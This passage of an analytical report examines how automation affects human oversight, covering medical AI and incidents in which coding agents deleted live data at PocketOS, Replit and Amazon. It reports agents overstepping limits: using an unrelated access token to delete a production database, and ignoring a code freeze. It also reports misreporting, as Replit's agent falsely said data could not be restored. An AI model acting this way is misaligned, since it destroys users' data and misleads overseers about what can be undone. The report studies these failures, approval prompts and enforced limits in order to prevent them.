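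At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without the AI, so the 12 in which it misled the pathologist make up at least 31% of the cases where it could have done so. That is close to the 35% among the dermatologists. The pathologists may have been no harder to mislead than the dermatologists, and may just have had a system that was seldom wrong.

A doctor's agreement with a wrong AI suggestion is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless researchers know what the doctor would have decided alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) addressed this by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with a simulated patient. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching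 diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference might be due to chance. Showing the AI's suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

The way an AI presents its advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists' answers matched wrong advice about 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis, about 30% when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% when they saw a ranked list of five possibilities. Overall accuracy was highest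 with step-by-step reasoning, 12.2 percentage points above no advice. But GPT-4 was also more accurate in that format, and its first suggestion was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so a few unusual cases could have affected the comparison.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, though this would take some time.

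Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

### Colonoscopy and skill decay

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills that automation left them little chance to practise. Researchers can look for this loss in colonoscopy, because software can mark possible growths on the live video of the bowel and hospitals already record how often doctors find growths. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous.

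In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The rate may have fallen because the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out growths. Sánchez lists other explanations that the study could not rule out, including seasonal variation, other changes over time and differences between patients. After the centres introduced AI, doctors still did some examinations without it, and the study counted only those. If the patients in those examinations were less likely to have adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

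Norwegian data suggest how large such a difference between patients would have to be. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer, but in only 30% of those examined because of symptoms. At those rates, about 22 in every 100 patients would have to shift from the surveillance group to the symptom group to lower detection by 6 percentage points. That would be a large shift, and the Polish researchers still found a decline after adjusting for other factors. But several smaller changes could add up, and a before-and-after study cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

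Pedersen and colleagues also tested for skill decay directly. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
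| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The researchers suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered a temporary effect. Those doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the risk is greatest when doctors alternate between examinations with and without AI, or when a hospital's AI system breaks down.

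The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors ranges from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, and the Polish estimate ranges from 11% to 47% lower. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. The inexperienced doctors were all gaining experience during the study, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

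Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over about three years. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving. This study has the same problem, because ordinary practice over three years could have offset a loss of skill.

### Findings that nobody asked for

An AI can also mislead a doctor by leaving something out. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Four language models received each scenario with each of three instructions.

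When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models included the second danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o included it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When asked to report only the nodule, none of them ever included it. The models could therefore identify the danger, but omitted it because of how the user had framed the task.

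The objection that the models were only following instructions is persuasive for the strictest instruction, which told them to mention nothing else. It is much weaker for the detailed work-up, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to know that the patient might die of something else. People make similar omissions. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

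Shin obtained similar results with images by adding a star or a faint disc to chest pictures and asking models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never reported the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The image set was small. It included two duplicated scenes and two pictures that were not X-rays, but removing these did not change the direction of the results. Across the seven models in the whole study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, so a hospital would need to test the model it uses.

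A trusting reader may miss the same danger because an accurate, detailed report on a nodule looks complete. The report gives no sign that the model detected something else, so the reader may look less carefully at the rest of the image. Shin did not test human readers, but the eye-tracking study gives some idea of what could happen. Suppose a reader finds 71% of dangers alone, but when using a model accepts every danger it reports and finds only 39% of those it omits. If the model reports 48% of dangers, the pair would find about 68%, slightly fewer than the reader alone. The model would have to report more than about 52% to help. The figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model that adds correct information could still make the overall result worse.

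A second model may provide some protection against omitted findings. In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin told another model to look for anything missing, and it restored every omitted finding. Hospitals could do the same, although such an open-ended check takes extra computing and gives doctors more to read.

### The Swedish screening trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in a real screening programme either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

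The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Assigning readers this way reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. They could also consult the software's findings, but they made the decisions.

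Sánchez summarises the outcomes from the trial's three published analyses:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, so the identical figures mean that AI-supported reading caused no more false alarms. Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, and their rate is the best check on whether radiologists missed cancers because they trusted the AI. That rate was 12% lower with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate was not meaningfully higher.

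The trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Per 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 140 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 21. Most of the difference may be cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, but some might never have needed treatment. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

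### Why the trial and the experiments differ

MASAI measured the overall effect of AI on screening, while the mammography experiments looked separately at what happened when the AI was wrong. Some Swedish radiologists may well have missed a cancer because the software gave it a low score. The trial shows that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

The division of work probably limited those losses. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected, and under the Swedish arrangement two radiologists would have read all of those examinations. A single radiologist who trusted the software too much could do the most damage among the other 13% and among the cancers that screening had missed, only 45% of which received the highest score.

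Sánchez suggests that the type of task also matters. A radiologist can check a marked area on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one without help. That could explain why AI has improved detection in several trials but did little for the doctors in Goh's trial. This is still a hypothesis, because MASAI did not vary these features one at a time.

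Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design that prevents automation bias in the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design gives up most of the labour saving from using AI.

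A good result in Sweden also doesn't show that a different product will work. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so it was hard for them to notice how badly the model was performing overall.

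## AI coding agents that deleted live data

A doctor can reject an AI's bad advice before it affects a patient, but a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, often acts on its own mistakes without that check. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test copy of the system, and the founder said nobody had asked it to delete anything. The company got its data back two days later, after the story had spread as one about a rogue AI that confessed.

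### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Software companies usually keep a test copy of their system, called staging, separate from production, the live version that customers use. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in staging when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

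To do that the agent needed an access token, which works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full control over the company's Railway account. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the command to delete a volume, and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway's backups of it seemed to be gone too.

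The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms that were his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Someone who deletes a volume on Railway's website can cancel the deletion within 48 hours, but the API had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request. Railway designed the API on the assumption that whoever sent a request knew what it would do. Abdelwahab thinks agents have made this assumption less reliable, because a person knows why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can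 drift.

People could make the same mistake, however. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes had used the same API command and deleted the one that held production data, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on the company's support forum. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway therefore knew that the missing delay could make a customer lose data, but it did not change the API until the PocketOS case.

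### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a token on a PocketOS machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nothing in the API prevented the deletion. They disagree about the token and the backups.

| | Crane, on 25 April | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token could do everything, and Railway gave no warning of this. | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious. |
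| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it. | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies offsite. |
| Data | Three months of records were missing. | Railway recovered everything. |

Railway is right that customers could create narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented the database's deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens differ only in where they work, and all allow the same operations. PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, presumably those of its live service. That token would have needed access to production, so it could also have deleted the production volume. Crane's complaint that he could not create a token for domains alone therefore seems correct.

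Crane had good reason to fear that the backups were lost, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Railway was able to restore the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration came within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. They made contact more than a day after the deletion. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but complains in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when Railway's senior staff understood how serious the problem was.

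The customer who had lost the data confirmed that it was recovered, but only Railway has said which copies it used and that nothing was missing. The employee who answered the forum post on 13 April had not mentioned any offsite copies, so an ordinary customer could hardly have counted on them.

Several other details come only from Crane: the nine seconds, the task he had given the agent, the purpose of the token and where the agent found it. Railway could see the request arrive but not the agent's conversation with its user, so Railway's statement that nobody told the agent to delete a database probably comes from Crane too.

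ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either. Cursor's records might show whether the agent needed approval to run commands, and whether anyone at PocketOS had relaxed that requirement. Cursor also offers a "sandbox", a closed environment that an agent must ask permission to leave. Cursor says agents usually ask to leave so they can reach the internet, which this agent had to do to contact Railway. A sandbox with those settings should have produced an approval prompt, but no public account establishes whether PocketOS was using one. Even in a sandbox, the agent might still have been able to read the token, since Cursor's documentation says that by default an agent can read files outside its project without asking.

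### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented changes to the live system, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval.

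When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an admission that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not restore the earlier version of the database, which HackerNoon notes was untrue. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

### Why the confessions are weak evidence

Crane also asked his agent why it had deleted the volume. The reply listed the agent's failings, such as guessing instead of checking, and included the sentence "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents the reply as the agent's admission, "on the record", that it knew the rules and ignored them.

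Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that studies have found they tend to appease users. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* also attributes the confession's tone to chatbots' obsequiousness. If a user asks a model to explain a disaster, it is likely to apologize and list its faults, whatever the cause was. The model could refer to the commands recorded earlier in the conversation, but it had no record of the computation that produced them.

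The reply also misdescribes the rules. The only rule it quotes about destructive actions forbids certain commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a database volume may well be worse than any of those commands, as the reply says, but it is not a git command. The agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. Anyone who relied on the confession would conclude that the agent had disobeyed a clear order about databases, but the reply quotes no such order.

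In its reply, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and this claim is worth investigating. It fits the events, and it would mean the agent had what Leveson calls a wrong process model, in this case a false picture of what the volume was connected to. Cursor or Crane could check the claim against the session's log, which should show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it and what text it generated just before the request. Investigators test human memories the same way. For example, they checked the Asiana 214 pilots' recollections against the flight data.

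### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that a model receives along with the rest of the conversation, and it makes some actions more likely and others less likely. An enforced limit is a check in the surrounding software that refuses a request whatever the model has generated. Replit's freeze seems to have been only an instruction. If the agent's database login had been read-only during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command to delete. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which is an enforced limit.

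Instructions are still useful because nobody can list every harmful command in advance, and a model that generally asks before destroying things may also ask in cases the rules' author forgot. But even a reliable instruction can fail in heavy use. If an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time and encounters 1,000 situations where breaking it looks like a quick fix, it will break the rule about once. Crane concludes that AI companies should not rely on instructions alone for protection. He wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that the agent cannot give itself, for instance by text message.

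Where software enforces a limit also matters. Railway already had confirmations and delays on its website. It also offered a special connection for agents, with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That bold claim can only apply to agents that use the connection. The PocketOS agent bypassed these safeguards by calling the API directly with a stored token.

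Railway's main remedy, announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, as they already could on the website. Customers have time to notice a mistaken deletion, so the software doesn't have to detect it. The undo period would have reduced the PocketOS incident to an interruption. It would not help if an agent emptied the database inside a volume without deleting the volume, so companies still need separate backups.

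Enforced limits can fail too. Cursor has a "Plan Mode", which is meant to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves its plan. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced this, after an agent had deleted files and shut down programs that were running. People can also configure the surrounding software wrongly. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small set-up mistake, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover the data. He later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both make the changes and carry them out.

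### Kiro and "user error, not AI error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer's access settings were broader than expected, and that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. According to Amazon, the incident affected one cost-tracking service for customers in one region of mainland China.

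Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and the access settings may have allowed it to. Amazon has not published a record detailed enough to show exactly what the engineer asked for or approved.

If by "user error" Amazon means that correct access settings would have prevented the interruption, it is probably right. But if the sources are right, a less drastic fix by the agent would also have prevented it, so Amazon's explanation does not rule out an error by the AI.

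Even if any tool could have done the same, as Amazon remarked, an AI agent may have been more likely to do it than an engineer. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers with too much access would delete and rebuild a live environment in one task out of 10,000, and that an agent would do so in one out of 1,000. The agent would then cause ten times as many interruptions under identical access settings. Amazon would need to compare the choices that agents and engineers make in similar situations to show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence.

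The phrase might instead mean that Kiro worked as designed. Amazon said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. This defence, like Boeing's and Ford's, doesn't settle whether the design suited the way people would use it. Busy engineers often have more access than a task requires, and a company that designs a coding agent can expect the agent to inherit that access.

It is also unclear who the "user" was. An engineer with broader access than expected may not have set up that access. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. These change the organisation's procedures as well as what an individual engineer must remember.

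Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service. Calling the incident "user error" therefore kept the blame inside the company but shifted it from a product Amazon sells to the engineer. The label has some merit as a statement about responsibility, because a person or company has to answer for the damage software causes.

A legal commentary on Mondaq makes a similar argument about PocketOS. It blames a series of preventable human and infrastructure failures, including excessive permissions and a lack of approval steps, and argues that an employee or contractor with the same access could have done the same damage. It wrongly describes the deletion request as unauthenticated. The request carried a valid token, which is why Railway's system carried it out. The commentary's advice on permissions and backups is sound, but the comparison with a contractor excuses the agent less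 than the commentary suggests. A contractor who used a password from an unrelated file to delete a client's disk would have made a serious error of judgement, however careless the client had been with the password.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Crane and the Mondaq commentary both recommend that a person approve destructive actions. Approval protects a system only if the person reads the prompt and can tell that the action is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on this.

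A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that it was a study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being measured. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

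Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check that Anthropic had developed blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is often called approval fatigue, and it resembles the fading attention that Bainbridge described. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked through quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline would come from a change in the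 mix of testers being measured.

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions. Most of these prompts concern routine commands that are correct to approve, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than action prompts and describe the work at a level where people have opinions. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the action prompts altogether by starting with permission checks switched off.

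The artificial setting could have made the 13.6% too low or too high. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment, and some may have assumed that the study's organisers would not let them do real harm. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably take more care. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often are not. The exact percentage is therefore a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary company. However, even if real developers caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

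Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the study to announce that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default, and in the same article it advertised that business customers who made the switch produce about 25% more finished code changes. In October it said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic also chose which results to publish and gave no figure, for example, for how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A check that blocks too much can score better on dangerous commands but also lead users to switch it off, as Parasuraman and Riley found with alarms.

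The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting but is weaker evidence about cause, because users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the systems flagged. If they flagged more trivial incidents in one mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of that mode's flagged sessions, even if it was equally common in both modes overall.

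Cursor, a competitor of Anthropic, also says that users stop inspecting approval prompts carefully as the prompts accumulate, and that running several agents at once makes this worse, though it was promoting its sandbox as the answer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Cursor warns in its documentation that its own automated check can make mistakes and "is not a security boundary". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

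Even an attentive person might not have saved PocketOS's database. The request contained a delete command and the volume's long identifier, but nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. A developer who had asked for work in staging, and believed the agent was still working there, could have read the whole request and approved it. Crane suggests requiring users to type a volume's name before deleting it. That would slow people down, but it would reveal the mistake only if the name made clear that customers depended on the volume.

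## What the eight cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, safety depended on a person behaving as the designers expected. Where a case includes several events, the table describes the main ones.

| Case | Design assumption | What happened in use | What the operator could see | Time to act | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | Pilots know when the autothrottle stops controlling speed. | Three pilots missed the change, and the aircraft became too slow. | The word HOLD, the falling speed and the runway | About 35 seconds after the speed fell below target | Yes, by going around, until about 11 seconds before impact |
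| Air France 447 | Crews use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. | A pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. | Many fault messages, none identifying the airspeed problem | Under a minute before the stall | Yes at first, by lowering the nose |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots correct an unwanted nose-down movement within seconds. | Two of three crews lost control. | Conflicting alerts, and nothing that identified MCAS | About nine seconds per activation, repeatedly | Yes, by trimming, but MCAS then started again |
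| Patriot | Crews catch the computer's mistakes. | Crews accepted two false missile reports. | A reported missile, and little to contradict it | About a minute for the Tornado | Barely, by aborting a missile in flight |
| Ford BlueCruise | A driver whose eyes point forwards is watching the road. | Two drivers did not brake for stopped cars. | The stopped cars | About 12 seconds in San Antonio and five in Philadelphia | No |
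| Waymo | A remote assistant answers correctly, or the car rejects bad advice. | The assistant answered wrongly, and the car passed a school bus. | Live video, but investigators have not said what it showed | The car waited for the answer | No, but nobody was hurt |
| Medical AI | Doctors notice wrong advice. | Doctors in experiments often followed it. | The image or case notes, as well as the advice | Enough to look again | Often, if someone finds the error in time |
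| PocketOS | Whoever sends a delete command knows what it will do. | A coding agent deleted the live database. | Perhaps nothing until the data had gone | Nine seconds | Yes, two days later, from copies |

Equipment failed in only some of the eight cases. Nothing broke on Asiana 214 or in the Ford crashes, but ice probably blocked Air France 447's probes, false sensor readings triggered MCAS, and the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power. Designers had counted on crews to contain faults like these.

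The cases do not support calling for more warnings in general, either. The Patriot crews lacked information, and the Asiana pilots needed something more noticeable than a word in green text. But the pilots of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 had more alerts than they could sort through. The driver in San Antonio could see the hazard, and the radiologists who followed wrong advice had the mammogram in front of them.

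Lack of time is a good explanation for some of the aviation cases, but it doesn't explain all eight cases. Waymo's car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had about 12 minutes for each case, yet those who received flawed advice still scored lower. People with plenty of time may not use it to check an answer that looks right.

Whether anyone could undo the damage depended partly on earlier decisions, such as Railway's decision to keep copies of PocketOS's data.

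### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Eight cases are too few to establish which kinds of failure recur. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selects 695 incidents in which an agent's dealings with people went wrong, drawn from two public databases that held 3,754 records of AI and automation incidents in June 2026. Its definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot.

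Autonomy was rated low in 453 incidents, where a person took part at each step, and high in 242, where the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed. Twelve types of failure were identified from the incidents themselves, and one incident can count under several types.

| Stage | Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting. | 63 | 25 |
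| | People cannot tell where information came from. | 184 | 40 |
| | Users cannot see what the agent is doing. | 19 | 19 |
| | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it. | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond the request. | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices before the error has effects. | 114 | 38 |
| | Someone notices but has no time to stop it. | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person fails. | 25 | 17 |
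| | Nobody can undo or correct the result. | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes. | 43 | 13 |
| | Permissions spread beyond their original purpose. | 16 | 28 |
| | Users come to depend on the agent. | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types occur at both levels but take different forms. In one type, the system goes beyond the request. A student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The student could discard the picture, but the agent had already spent the journalist's money.

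Failed attempts to stop an agent differ in the same way. Replika's companion chatbot kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. An agent called OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta employee's emails after she sent stop commands from her phone, and it deleted more than 200 before she could reach her computer and shut it down. Some of the types also describe older automation, such as MCAS, which started again after pilots had corrected it.

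The counts do not measure failure rates, because nobody knows how many times people used the agents without trouble. Suppose a chatbot fails once in a million conversations and an agent fails once in a thousand tasks. Over a billion conversations and 100,000 tasks, the chatbot would produce 1,000 failures and the agent only 100, even though the agent's failure rate is a thousand times the chatbot's. The databases also depend on what reporters cover, so they probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories in English.

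The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. None of the 23 needed a new type, which is some evidence that the list of types is complete.

The finding that every type occurs at both levels is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the list from mostly low-autonomy incidents and that the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so differences between the groups may reflect newer products as well as greater autonomy. They conclude that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on the model itself. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model on the same task when deployed in different ways. They also rely on press accounts.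 They cite the deletion of PocketOS's backups as an action that removed the means of reversing it, although Railway restored the data.

It is even harder to establish causes from such records. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović et al., 2026) attributes 83% of workplace AI incidents to systems whose traits differed from those workers wanted, such as being imaginative when the task called for practicality. The study used a language model to judge from news stories whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch. News stories seldom contain enough detail to tell, and comparing 12 pairs of traits gives many chances to find a mismatch.

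### Does more automation make failures worse?

Experiments can compare degrees of automation more directly. The degree is low when a system only highlights information, higher when it recommends an action, and higher still when it also carries out the action. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that more automation improves routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

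Their main evidence is their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average of +0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and less awareness of the situation (−0.29).

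The pattern looked strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments with this change, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. But the individual results imply that the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. The same three researchers conducted both, and two of the three also worked on the meta-analysis. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments.

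Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear control room simulator, with different degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

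Wickens and colleagues raised several objections:

- The fault in the simulator was a valve that failed to close. The computer support kept working, so the study did not test what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings mattered, not what the readings currently were.
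- Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- The operators' own ratings of feeling out of touch with the process did follow the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Elsewhere, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build up knowledge of how people perform by studying complex systems instead of deducing it.

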